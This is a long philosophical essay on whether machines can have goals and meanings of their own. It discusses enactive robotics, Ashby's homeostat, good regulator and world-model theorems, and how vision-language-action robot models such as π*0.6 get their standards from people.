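In their 1991 book, Varela, Thompson and Rosch illustrated self-generated significance with Bittorio, a simulated ring of cells. Each cell is either 0 or 1, and its next state depends on the states of other cells. Random 0s and 1s in the ring's surroundings can also change some of its cells. With the right rules, Bittorio develops differently after an odd number of disturbances in sequence than after an even number. Varela and his colleagues concluded that it picks out a domain of significance from a random background.

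Bittorio can't act on its surroundings, though. It has no motor, and since the surroundings are random, there would be no regular relation between movement and sensation for it to learn. A network like this might be closed in the sense that its cells affect one another, but it couldn't have the habit of passing a sofa on the left.

Miguel Aguilera and his colleagues have shown in simulation how movement can be part of such a network. Their robot has two wheels and moves towards a light, and its simple "brain" consists of two coupled rhythms, one for sensing and one for moving. The researchers recorded everything the robot sensed on a run and played the recording to an identical robot, whose own movements therefore had no effect on what it sensed. Tiny differences at the start or small fluctuations were enough to change the course of the second robot's inner activity, which wandered through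 almost all of its possible states. The first robot's activity kept to a distinctive pattern, even when the researchers added noise, because the robot could correct for a disturbance by moving.

In a later simulation with three rhythms and two lights, the connections between the rhythms also changed with use. Dozens of patterns of activity appeared, with regular routes from one to the next. Replaying the recorded input to a twin again produced a different network. This robot's equivalent of death would be a disruption long enough to erase the patterns and routes permanently, leaving it unable to behave coherently.

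These experiments make the proposal more precise, since researchers could measure how much disruption a network of patterns survives. They also show that a closed network need not be cut off from the world, because the free robot's pattern exists only while the robot moves and senses. But they don't show that the robot has a stake in preserving the pattern. The sun and a planet also maintain an orbit together, and we could measure how hard a blow would end it, but neither has a stake in the orbit.

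### Ashby's homeostat

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby built the **homeostat**, an electromechanical device, to show how a machine could find a stable way of working without instructions for every disturbance. Certain "essential variables" have to stay within limits. If one goes outside its limits, the device randomly changes its own settings until the variable returns. Ashby called this **ultrastability** and proposed that mammals learn in a similar way.

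We can add a simple version to the turntable that follows a lamp. The turntable still corrects half of the offset at each step, but whenever the offset exceeds 12 degrees, a coin toss determines whether the circuit reverses its signal to the motor. Someone swaps the motor's wires while the lamp is 6 degrees off centre. The offset grows to 9 degrees and then to 13.5, which triggers a toss. The result is "keep", and the offset grows to 20.25. The next toss comes up "reverse", and the offset falls to about 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5.

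The turntable has recovered without detecting that the wires were the problem. But the engineer still sets the standard, as with the simpler circuit that reverses the motor whenever the offset grows.

### A robot that recovers from swapped sensors

*Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) brought Ashby's idea into robotics, but the limits in its simulated robot apply to the robot's inner activity, so the rule that corrects it isn't defined in terms of lights.

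The robot senses light on its left and right. It approaches a light, which after a while disappears, and another appears some distance away. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select controllers for approaching a long series of lights and for keeping each artificial nerve cell's average firing rate from becoming too high or too low. When a cell's rate leaves this range, the connections change, as in the later robot that chose between two lights. Here, the rule for changing them also evolved.

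Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. The robots lost their ability to approach lights, and in most cases this drove some of their cells out of range and set off changes in the connections. After a long period of failure, they approached lights again. Di Paolo also drastically changed the strength of the sensors and motors, and the robots eventually adapted to these changes too.

*Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with* (2010), which builds on this model, describes it as a minimal version of a psychological experiment that Taylor (not the Taylor who criticised Rosenblueth) carried out on a person in 1962. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, add that people who wear vision-distorting goggles also adapt eventually, and that evolution can hardly have prepared them specifically for this.

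Di Paolo's robot hadn't been evolved to cope with swapped sensors either. Evolution had selected only for controllers whose cells stayed in range while the robot approached lights. After the swap, the robot turned away from lights, its cells left their range, and its connections kept changing. Evolution had happened to link the cells' stability to approaching lights, so in the robots that recovered, the connections stopped changing once the robot was approaching lights and its cells were stable again. Froese and Ziemke describe a simulated robot by Izquierdo and Harvey that learns whether to look for food where it is warmer or colder, and can relearn this when conditions change, although its connections never change. But it was evolved to do exactly this kind of relearning, so it is weaker evidence of a general ability to recover.

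Di Paolo's robot may not have been recovering by its own standard. Froese and Ziemke say that the limits on its cells are "externally imposed". They also call the link between inner stability and successful behaviour largely arbitrary, because another robot's cells might return to their range while it sat in a dark corner. An experimenter would consider that robot a failure even though its cells were following their rule exactly.

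The made-to-order bacterium ate syrup instead of oil, and that gap between two standards was evidence that one of them belonged to the bacterium. The gap between approaching lights and keeping cells in range doesn't show this about the robot, because the experimenter set both requirements. The robot also isn't harmed when a cell is outside its range. If the cell never returned to its range, the connections would keep changing.

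The robot can change its connections but not the range that triggers the changes, so it still follows a course that others set. Di Paolo and colleagues think an autonomous system can have limits, since even a free system has to constrain itself, but some of the constraints have to come from its own activity. *Toward Spinozist Robotics* (Iizuka and Di Paolo, 2007) extends this work to lasting preferences, like those of the robot with two lights.

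Still, the robot is good evidence that a machine without a metabolism can do something like what Di Paolo later called adaptivity, even after disruptions that nobody planned for. But the robot lacks one part of adaptivity, a limit that matters to it.

### Two principles for a different kind of robot

Froese and Ziemke think earlier robots lacked this too. In the late 1990s, Rodney Brooks, who had helped persuade researchers to give AI a body, suggested that they might all have missed some general truth about living systems, because their robots couldn't match even an insect. Brooks was worried about how well robots performed, but Froese and Ziemke argue that even a robot that performed well wouldn't necessarily care about anything it did. They accept that purposeful behaviour requires a loop between sensing and moving, but don't think the loop is enough.

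Froese and Ziemke argue that giving a robot a component for motivation doesn't help it generate its own norms. They discuss one of Domenico Parisi's robots, which has two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. Like the robot's other inputs, these affect what it does, but only an observer takes one of them to mean thirst. If we swapped the two labels in the engineer's notes, the robot would behave the same. Froese and Ziemke conclude that such a component merely makes the path from sensors to motors more complicated.

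They propose two principles for designing something better:

1. The system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description.
2. It must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability.

On a weak reading of the second principle, an engineer may set the limit, and Di Paolo's robot meets this requirement. On the strong reading, the limit has to come from the identity that the first principle requires, and none of the robots discussed meets that requirement.

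The first principle requires that a system need to stay active to go on existing, a need the turntable's parts lacked. Froese and Ziemke say that an organism that stops working is no longer an organism. This is a little too simple, since laboratories freeze bacteria and revive them later, but a thawed bacterium must resume its activity or break down.

The first principle would also make a machine more robust. A cell rebuilds the machinery it uses to rebuild itself, but the coin-tossing circuit in our turntable protects only the offset, so nothing repairs the circuit if it burns out.

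Froese and Ziemke say that satisfying the first principle is the "hard problem" of enactive AI. They think the principle rules out building an agent directly, and also rules out artificial evolution, because someone has to specify the individuals before a program can select among them. Like Di Paolo and Iizuka, they recommend designing the conditions in which an agent could form by itself. This may be good practical advice, but I don't think it follows from the principle. The made-to-order bacterium is designed directly, yet it generates its own identity as well as any other bacterium does.

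### Living on what it finds

EcoBot-II, a robot built by Chris Melhuish and his colleagues, comes closer to having something at stake. It carries living microbes that digest unrefined organic matter and produce electricity from it. If it could gather enough of this matter to keep itself running, it would seem to be in a more serious position than a robot with a flat battery, because the microbes might die.

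Froese and Ziemke still deny that the robot has a metabolism of its own, and Melhuish and his colleagues themselves call the relationship between microbes and robot a symbiosis. The microbes keep themselves alive, but the robot's frame, wheels and circuits would remain intact if the microbes died, so the need to find food belongs to the microbes and to whoever wants the robot to keep moving.

Froese and Ziemke then suggest looking at the activity instead of the robot. The robot has to forage to feed the microbes, and it needs the energy they produce to keep foraging. Foraging and energy production would then sustain each other, and together they might form an autonomous system even though the robot isn't one. On this view, a turn that leads away from food would be a failure for the foraging.

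Foraging is like a habit in that both last as long as they keep bringing about their own conditions, so it is no odder to say that foraging has interests than to say that a habit does. The more serious difficulty is finding out whether such a system exists. A technician could feed the microbes by hand, so they don't need the robot to forage. With a cell, we can look for a membrane, but Froese and Ziemke admit that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system among patterns of activity.

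### Cells in a computer

A computer can simulate a membrane as well. Bourgine and Stewart's mathematical model of a cell, as Froese and Ziemke describe it, contains four kinds of component. As drift in from outside. When two As meet the inner surface of the membrane, they combine into a B. The membrane consists of Cs, which gradually decay into Ds that float away, leaving holes. When a B meets a hole, it turns into a C and fills it. If we remove the As, or stop the membrane from helping them combine, no Bs form, the holes stay open and the membrane disintegrates.

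Ikegami and Suzuki simulated a similar cell whose membrane could shift, and found that it moved towards places with more of the raw material it needed. The cell had no sensors or motor. It moved because its membrane broke and healed more often on the side facing away from the raw material. Round cells moved more efficiently than spiky ones.

Such a simulated cell arguably meets the enactive conditions, since neither of Varela's two conditions for autonomy requires the processes to be chemical. The steps of a running program really do cause one another, and the simulated membrane lasts only as long as the other processes keep repairing it. Froese and Ziemke count Bourgine and Stewart's model as satisfying their own first principle.

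But they also distinguish a model of an autonomous system from an actual one, and report that enactive theorists disagree about whether a computer model can be both. Varela called his own simulations a kind of proof of concept, and Froese and Ziemke treat such models as thought experiments whose consequences are too complicated to work out without a computer.

The usual objection is that a simulated need isn't a need, just as simulated photosynthesis makes no sugar. One reason to think so is that the simulated membrane decays only because the program has a rule that removes Cs. If a programmer deleted that rule, the cell would last indefinitely without raw material and the rest of the program would work as before, but nobody can stop a bacterium from decaying and leave it otherwise active. This difference supports the objection better than the fact that someone could pause the program, which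 can't establish it because someone can also freeze a bacterium.

A defender might answer that deleting the rule changes the laws of the cell's world, and that we wouldn't need food either if the laws of ours were different enough. This is fair if the simulated cell has a world of its own. But if it is just a pattern in a computer's memory, it is subject to the same physics as everything else in the room, and the memory is in no danger under that physics.

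Unlike the simulated cell, our household robot really does go past the sofa, so its habit isn't a simulation. But the habit fades only because a line of its program multiplies s by 0.8, and a programmer could delete that line too. An engineer could remedy this by storing the habit's strength as an electric charge that leaks away and is topped up by each trip on the left. The fading would then be as real as the decay of a membrane. The old disagreement with Maturana about whether lasting is good for the thing that lasts would remain.

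We can also imagine a robot whose motors, joints and sensors wear out within days, and which must build replacements from scrap before they fail. If its parts produced one another and it could detect when it was running short of something, it would satisfy both of Froese and Ziemke's principles on the strong reading, although it contained no living cells. They define life as this general kind of self-production combined with adaptivity, so they would have to call the robot alive. On their definition, a machine can't satisfy both principles without being alive, but it might be alive without being made of anything biological. A theorist who relies on habits doesn't need the robot to be alive in either sense, because its habits could depend on one another even if its body lasted a century.

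## Whether successful control requires a model of the surroundings

The household robot's habit of passing the sofa on the left depends on a number for the habit's strength, and nothing in the example records the sofa's width or position. Rodney Brooks made a principle of storing so little about the surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton quote him as saying that "the world is its own best model", because the most reliable and up-to-date information is always in the world itself.

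If Brooks is wrong, and a thing can control its surroundings only if something inside it stands for them, then a missile's success would show that part of it stands for the aircraft, regardless of who built the missile or whether it keeps itself in existence. Several mathematical results seem to prove something like this requirement.

Bees offer some support for Brooks. A returning bee has to fly through the narrow opening of its hive, which is hard for a drone with a camera. Pak describes experiments in which Mandyam Srinivasan and his colleagues had bees fly along a corridor with vertical markers on both walls. The researchers could control how close the bees flew to one side by changing the spacing of the markers. The bees seem to steer by how the edges move across their view, which doesn't require them to know how wide the opening is. But a bee's brain may contain much more than this,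 so it is easier to begin with a device that has no hidden parts.

### The arms of a steam governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two weighted arms hanging from it. When the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outward, and a linkage partly closes the valve that admits steam. When the spindle slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. If the arms are 40 centimetres long and we ignore the weight of the linkage, they settle at about 52 degrees from the vertical at 60 turns a minute and at about 59 degrees at 66 turns.

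The philosopher Tim van Gelder holds that the governor regulates the engine without representing anything, but the philosopher William Bechtel holds that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed.

In van Gelder's favor, we can explain the whole device by describing how the speed affects the arms and how the arms affect the speed, and the word "represents" adds nothing. The arms also take time to move, so their angle doesn't quite match the speed while the speed is changing. In Bechtel's favor, the valve responds to the speed only through the arms. If we clamp them at 52 degrees, the valve stays where it would be at 60 turns a minute, however fast the engine is running.

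The angle of the arms therefore stands in for the engine's speed, in the modest sense that the valve responds to the speed by way of the angle. Clamping the arms even seems to produce an error, but it is an error only because the mill's owner wants a steady speed. So Bechtel could be right that the arms represent the speed, and their content could still derive from the owner's purposes.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

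The engineer Roger Conant and Ashby, who built the homeostat, made a much more general claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They presented a theorem that they thought meant anyone designing a regulator had to build a model. They also hoped neurologists could learn from it what a brain has to do.

The theorem concerns three variables. S is what the regulator has to deal with, such as the weather. R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, such as the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby assume that every event in S has a fixed probability, that the regulator's response can depend on S, and that each combination of S and R has one definite outcome. They count a regulator as optimal if it makes the **entropy** of the outcomes as small as possible:

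H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is 0 if the outcome is always the same. Suppose half of all days are mild and half are cold. On mild days, the room stays at 20 degrees with the heating off. On cold days, the high setting also gives 20 degrees, but the low setting gives 15. If the regulator's setting on cold days is random, with equal odds of high and low, the room is at 20 degrees on three days out of four, and the entropy of its temperature is about 0.81 bits. If the regulator always uses the high setting on cold days, the entropy is 0.

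The proof generalises this example. If a regulator responds to the same event in two different ways, and the outcomes differ, we can always lower the entropy by shifting probability from one response to the other. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. It may mix responses that lead to the same outcome, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two identical heaters, but it would do just as well using the same heater every time. The *simplest* optimal regulator always responds to the same event in the same way, so its action is a function of S.

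The theorem proves only this. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping". Even by this definition, not every good regulator is a model. They concede that the regulator with two heaters can be optimal without being one, and describe regulators of this kind as "unnecessarily complex".

The definition is also very weak. If a building is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees in all weathers, its simplest optimal regulator does nothing. Doing nothing is a constant function of the weather, so the regulator counts as a model of the weather, but we would normally expect a model to let us reconstruct something about the thing modelled. John Wentworth makes this complaint in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, where he says the theorem may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

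A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit (about 177 degrees Celsius). It counts as a good regulator because the temperature hardly varies.

In a comment on that post, Richard Kennaway objects that the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat, because it measures the room's temperature (Z) and not the weather (S). Conant and Ashby thought that the theorem covered devices that respond to their own errors, but they considered such devices inferior because they can correct an error only after it occurs. By contrast, when icy air blows past a cow, her blood gets warmer without first getting colder, because her skin detects the cold. Kennaway's objection matters here because the turntable and the missile also respond to errors.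 But even if he is mistaken, the theorem shows only that their responses are a function of something.

### A running total that keeps up with the lamp

A better argument for internal models comes from control theory. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that control theorists took up Conant and Ashby's idea as the **internal model principle**, and cites a 1976 paper by Francis and Wonham for the principle. The turntable example illustrates the reasoning behind it.

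When the lamp moves one degree to the right at every step, the turntable stays 2 degrees behind it. To follow the lamp without any lag, it would have to go on turning one degree per step when the camera detects no error. A fixed extra turn of one degree would work for this lamp but not for a faster one. So we let the circuit store a number, m, which starts at 0:

turn = 0.5·e + m

m(next step) = m + 0.1·e

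m keeps changing as long as there is an error, so the turntable can settle only when the error is zero. If it starts 2 degrees behind, the error drops below a tenth of a degree after nine steps. The turntable then goes very slightly past the lamp and comes back, and m settles at 1. Engineers call a running total like m an **integrator**. Without one, the turntable would always respond to zero error in the same way, which could be right for only one lamp speed.

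Once the turntable has settled, m equals the lamp's speed in degrees per step. If someone covers the camera and the circuit treats this as zero error, the table keeps turning at that speed. To follow a lamp that swings from side to side without error, the circuit would have to generate a matching swing. Such a circuit seems much more like a model than does a regulator that never does anything.

Watt's governor has no integrator. When the engine has to drive more looms, the valve must open wider, which requires the arms to hang lower and the engine to run slightly slower. Most mill owners could accept this small error, and the argument for an integrator applies only if the error has to be exactly zero.

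Even then, the running total need not be inside the circuits. The original turntable can handle a stationary lamp because the table stays where the motor leaves it, so its angle is the sum of all its turns. It is also unclear what m represents. It would settle at 1 if the lamp stood still and a bad bearing let the table slip back one degree at each step. If a loose belt delivered only four fifths of each turn, m would settle at 1.25 for the same moving lamp. An engineer could say that m represents the lamp's speed or the extra turn needed to cancel the error, whatever its cause.

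### Beliefs for a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues prove that an engineer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates as its sensors supply new information. The theorem therefore leaves the choice of interpretation to the engineer.

In this framework, time passes in steps and nothing is random. An observer first decides which combined states of the controller and its surroundings count as good. The controller is a good regulator if some of these good states form a set that the pair never leaves once inside.

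Imagine a thermostat whose heating warms a room by one degree per step when it is on, while the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19. At 20, it leaves the heating as it was. The room then goes from 19 to 20 to 21 and back again, so the pair never leaves these four states:

| Heating | Room temperatures that occur with it | Belief the observer can attribute |
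|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | "It is 19 or 20 degrees" |
| Off | 20 or 21 | "It is 20 or 21 degrees" |

The thermostat's beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. If the heating is on and the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches to "off", and its new belief includes 21 degrees as a possible temperature. A person would know that the temperature was exactly 21, but Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget details it no longer needs. If every temperature from 19 to 21 counts as good, the thermostat also "believes" at every step that its goal is satisfied.

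Virgo and colleagues prove that a controller is a good regulator in the first sense exactly when an observer can attribute such beliefs and goals to it. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't have to exclude complicated regulators. The theorem also applies to an animal that regulates its own body temperature, and even then the model is of the animal's surroundings.

But the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without sensing anything or changing its state. By the theorem, we can say it always believes that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues don't think we should take this seriously, because the belief never depends on anything the doorstop does. They contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. Brooks can accept a theorem that allows such trivial models, since his robots might be more like the doorstop than the detective.

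The observer also has to choose where the controller ends and its surroundings begin, what its goal is, and which group of good states it relies on. Different choices lead the observer to attribute different beliefs to the controller. If we move the thermostat to a freezing shed, one observer can say that it falsely believes the shed is at 19 or 20 degrees, and another can choose a model in which it makes no mistake. Virgo and colleagues agree with Dennett that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but say that the norms and beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the system.

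They suggest that enactive theorists might remove one of these choices by counting a state as good only if the system still exists in it. This would work for a bacterium, but a thermostat still exists at 5 degrees and at 35, so under this rule 20 degrees would be no better than either.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

Robots that can carry out many different instructions might need a less trivial model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals, we can recover an approximate model of its surroundings from its choices alone. They define a **world model** as a table of probabilities, one for each result of each action in each situation.

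The argument assumes that the surroundings have finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any one to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one situation to another never changes. It also assumes that the agent always knows which situation it is in, doesn't choose at random, and accepts goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in a row. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is assumed to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

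Suppose that a household robot has a 60 per cent chance of crossing a rug without spilling anything, but the engineer doesn't know this. She gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then make ten crossings of which at most r are free of spills, or turn right and then make ten of which more than r are. If r is 5, turning right is better, because the chance of more than five spill-free crossings is about 63 per cent. If r is 6, turning left is better, because the chance of at most six is about 62 per cent. A competent robot therefore switches from right to left when r goes from 5 to 6, and the engineer can conclude from this switch that the probability of a spill-free crossing is about 0.6, without watching any crossings.

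An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues show that the error for a probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 for goals with 101 sub-goals and about 0.007 for goals with 10,001. So the better an agent is at long tasks, the more accurate the model we can recover from it.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities. To choose between the rug and a slippery floor, the robot only has to rank them by safety, without estimating how safe either one is. The turntable and the missile fall even further short of the theorem's conditions because they accept no instructions. On this evidence, a controller can do one short-sighted job perfectly without a model.

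The conditions are demanding even for a robot, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens when an agent violates them. They trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 situations and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee worthless. But if an agent did well *on average* at long goals, the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent good at every goal is generally impossible, so we should expect to recover models of some parts of an agent's world but not others.

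### A model for whom?

The engineer who questions the robot learns the number 0.6 and can use it for any purpose. It doesn't follow that the robot has this number anywhere or could use it to plan a new task. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode the model, not that the agent uses it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

The robot turns left or right at the proper moment, and it couldn't do so reliably unless its choices depended somehow on how often it spills. Tree rings, by contrast, correspond to a tree's age without guiding anything the tree does. A defender of the model could say that the robot uses the information that guides so many of its choices, whether or not that information is all in one place. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that some people use "world model" so broadly that even a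 rule for choosing actions implicitly contains one.

An extension of the theorem shows how little a world model can involve. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves similar results for agents that choose at random or can't observe everything, even if every situation looks the same to them. Suppose a blind robot has to visit a certain spot on the rug ten times, with no time limit. It will eventually succeed by wandering at random, without ever noticing that it has reached the spot. To be optimal, it only needs to turn left or right correctly at the start. Cifuentes points out that the robot must still know which goal is more likely to succeed, but admits that it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned what the robot observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

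The theorem also does not cover how the robot came to make the correct choice at the start. An engineer could have programmed that choice. A robot that worked it out from its own sensors would deserve more credit for it, just as the engineers exploring the *Titanic* deserve credit for working out the control panel themselves.

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal described such a case in 2003, in which a simulated agent works out the dimension of physical space from its own inputs and outputs. We can see how this is possible by imagining a camera that always faces north, on a wheeled base in a dark room with one lamp. The camera can roll north or south, roll east or west, and change its focus, so the picture can vary in three independent ways while the lamp stays the same. The lamp can move in two directions and change colour, so the picture can also vary in three ways while the camera stays the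 same.

If all of these were different, the picture would vary in six ways when both the camera and the lamp changed. In fact it varies in only four, because moving the lamp a metre east has the same effect as moving the camera a metre west. The two missing ways are the two dimensions of the floor:

3 + 3 − 4 = 2

The camera's controller could do this calculation without any information about whether its signals came from a camera or went to a wheel. But the camera would need to move, because a controller whose camera was fixed to the wall couldn't detect that movement can reverse some changes in the picture.

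This is a discovery about the surroundings that no designer has to supply. But so far the number 2 is only the result of a calculation, which an engineer could print out and read. It is more useful to the controller if it makes the controller roll after the lamp when the picture shifts but not when the lamp changes colour. Even then, someone has to explain why restoring the old picture would count as success.

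### Predicting a traffic light and changing it

Noë and Thompson disagree about the missile, but they have since joined Goddu in distinguishing prediction from a kind of understanding that involves action. Rafiee and Sutton report an example the three gave in 2024, of a system that has learned how traffic lights behave. It can predict that yellow will follow green and red will follow yellow, but it doesn't understand how anyone could change the sequence. Rafiee and Sutton add that if the light breaks down, the system has nothing to fall back on. They are thinking of programs that generate video, which learn by observing and never intervene.

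A controller intervenes in its surroundings, but that alone doesn't exempt it from this criticism. The turntable's movements change what its camera receives, and the integrator allows for the lamp's speed. Someone could still build a turntable that swung round in time with a lamp on a fixed schedule. Its movements would just be part of the pattern, and it would be no better prepared for a change in the schedule than the video program is.

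The agents that Richens and colleagues describe do better because their world model predicts what will happen if they take a particular action, not just what usually comes next. An agent that had to cross many roads to reach many destinations would have to learn that pressing the button at a crossing stops the cars.

The agent could still be unprepared for a breakdown. Suppose that pressing the button turns the cars' light red and the walkers' light green at the same moment. The agent can plan every journey without knowing whether one light switches the other or a box on the pole switches both. The difference matters only if someone disconnects the cars' light. Richens and colleagues make the general point that an agent can succeed at new goals in an unchanging world without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, but needs to know this to adapt when the world changes.

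A system can also adapt by trial and error, without any causal knowledge. Di Paolo's simulated robots recovered from swapped sensors, and the coin-tossing turntable recovered from swapped wires. Unlike the video program, both have a way to respond when the usual pattern breaks. But the turntable would also toss its coin if its wires were fine and someone were carrying the lamp away too fast, and then reversing the motor would make things worse.

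## Where the goals and meanings of current robot controllers come from

The household robot in the earlier examples was imaginary, but real robots now carry out requests in ordinary English. Many of them run on a **vision-language-action model**, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, describes one in detail. Versions of the model, also called π\*0.6, control a pair of robot arms that fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso, once for 13 hours without a break. The turntable's builder decided how it should respond to each picture, but nobody did this for the espresso robot, so it is less obvious where its goals and meanings come from.

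### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone types "make me an espresso". The model receives this sentence, pictures from three cameras (one between the arms and one on each wrist), and the current positions of the joints and grippers. A large network turns these inputs into lists of numbers and also produces a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup". This network began as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on text and images.

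A smaller network, the **action expert**, uses these numbers and the description to produce a sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, 50 for each second of movement, by a method called flow matching. Suppose a human operator in the same situation moved one joint to 30 degrees. During training, a program picks a random starting number, say 10, and a point on the way to 30, say 15. It then adjusts the network so that at 15 it outputs +20, the whole distance from 10 to 30. When the robot is working, with no operator's answer to aim for, the network starts from a random number again and covers a fifth of the distance at a time, so it might go from 10 to 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30.

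This method helps because people do the same job in different ways. If half the operators reached for a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that had learned their average would push the gripper straight into the cup. Different random starting numbers can lead to different movements, so the network can produce a reach from either side.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model from the same company. The model produces 50 commands at a time, but the robot carries out only 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new set. The robot carries out 50 commands a second, so its movements are updated from new pictures two or three times a second. If a cup slips, the next pictures show this and the robot can change its movements.

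Both models use feedback, but it is hard to find a set point in the espresso robot. The turntable stores the number of the middle column, whereas no one gave the espresso robot a number for where the cup should be. π0.7 can use something more like a set point. A second network generates images of what the cameras should show in the near future, and the action expert finds movements that would lead from the current view to that one.

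### Who supplied the standard

The espresso robot learned from three kinds of material:

| Material | What it contributes | Who supplied the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images from the web | Connections between words and how things look | The people who wrote the text and described the images |
| Recordings of people operating robots | Connections between a view, an instruction and suitable movements | The operators, and the people who labelled the recordings |
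| The robot's own attempts | Which movements speed up the task, slow it down or ruin it | The people who judge and correct the attempts, and the engineers who decide what delay and failure cost |

With the first two, the model mostly learns to reproduce what people wrote and did. The recordings alone cover tens of thousands of hours on many types of robot. The third is more like practice, with people judging after each attempt whether the robot succeeded. For espresso, success means finishing within 200 seconds without a serious mistake such as spilling the coffee. The robot loses one point for every time step and a large fixed number of points if the attempt fails.

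From these scores, another network learns to predict how many steps remain. Suppose it predicts 3,000 steps, or one minute, and a second later predicts 2,900. The robot has used 50 steps and come 100 steps closer to finishing, so its movements were better than expected by 50:

−50 + (−2,900) − (−3,000) = 50

If it had knocked the cup over and the prediction had risen to 3,200, the result would have been −250. (The real system rescales these numbers.) A program labels each movement "positive" if its result is above a threshold for the task, and "negative" if it isn't. The model then learns from all the movements and their labels. When the robot is working, the model's input includes "Advantage: positive", so it produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

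The one exception is that when an operator takes over to correct the robot, the program labels the operator's movements positive regardless of the prediction. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if we assume that experts always make good corrections.

Another of their experiments shows that people can choose the standard freely. One version of the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the team counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. If the team had wanted the collar down, the same method would presumably have taught the robot that.

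In π0.7, the request can also specify how well the robot should do the task. People scored recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the stretches that contained mistakes, and the model learned from both good and bad recordings. A full request can include "Quality: 5" and "Mistake: false", and Ai and colleagues always use these settings when the robot is working. Someone could presumably ask for quality 1, just as they could turn a thermostat down to 5 degrees. A goal that people can turn down may still be a system's own, as hunger is, but folding a shirt badly does the robot no harm.

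Physical Intelligence's customers can now supply the standard as well. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), the company offers other firms access to its newest model, which it doesn't name. The latest named model on its list of releases is still π0.7. A firm uploads its own demonstrations, trains the model on them, tests it on a robot, and uses the failures to decide what to record next. A failure is any result the firm didn't want, such as an ingredient falling off a scoop.

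### Is the meaning of "cup" borrowed or earned?

The sentence "pick up the cup" gets its meaning from English speakers, and would mean the same whatever machine received it. The state that the sentence and the sight of a cup produce in the network is a better candidate for meaning of the robot's own, because it guides the gripper without anyone reading it.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Neither has a separate component for connecting words to things. The part that produces movements receives information about the scene and the instruction only through the larger vision-language network, so Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that grounding is "entirely inherited" from that network. "Inherited" here describes the route that information takes. The meaning need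 not all come from the web, because they add that the larger network may develop its representations during robot training as well as before it.

This seems to happen in the espresso robot. Its designers prevent the action expert's errors from altering the larger network, but they also train that network to predict the robot's movements in coded form. So recordings of grippers closing on cups can change states that the network first learned from captions and photographs.

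Two imaginary robots show what web data and robot recordings each contribute. The first is trained only on the web. It may answer questions about cups, but it has never learned which joint movements would lift one. The second is trained without any text, on recordings that its operators label with numbers, such as 17 for picking up a cup and 18 for picking up a spoon. With enough recordings, it might reliably pick up a cup whenever someone enters 17. Its state would then be connected to cups without English, although people still chose the number. It might fail to pick up a cup with an unusual shape, because it couldn't draw on the many pictures that people have labelled "cup".

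The espresso robot combines the two, so its meanings are partly borrowed and partly earned. What it gets from the demonstrations is hardly earned, because a person was steering the gripper when it touched the cup, and the model learned to copy the movement. What happens to the cup matters more directly when the robot practices, because dropping it can cause a movement to be labeled negative.

Copying can still achieve a good deal. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that researchers could make a robot's gripper move more slowly by altering features inside its network, even though the network had received no feedback on what its movement codes meant or led to.

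So a network can develop inner states that control movement without ever finding out whether the movement worked.

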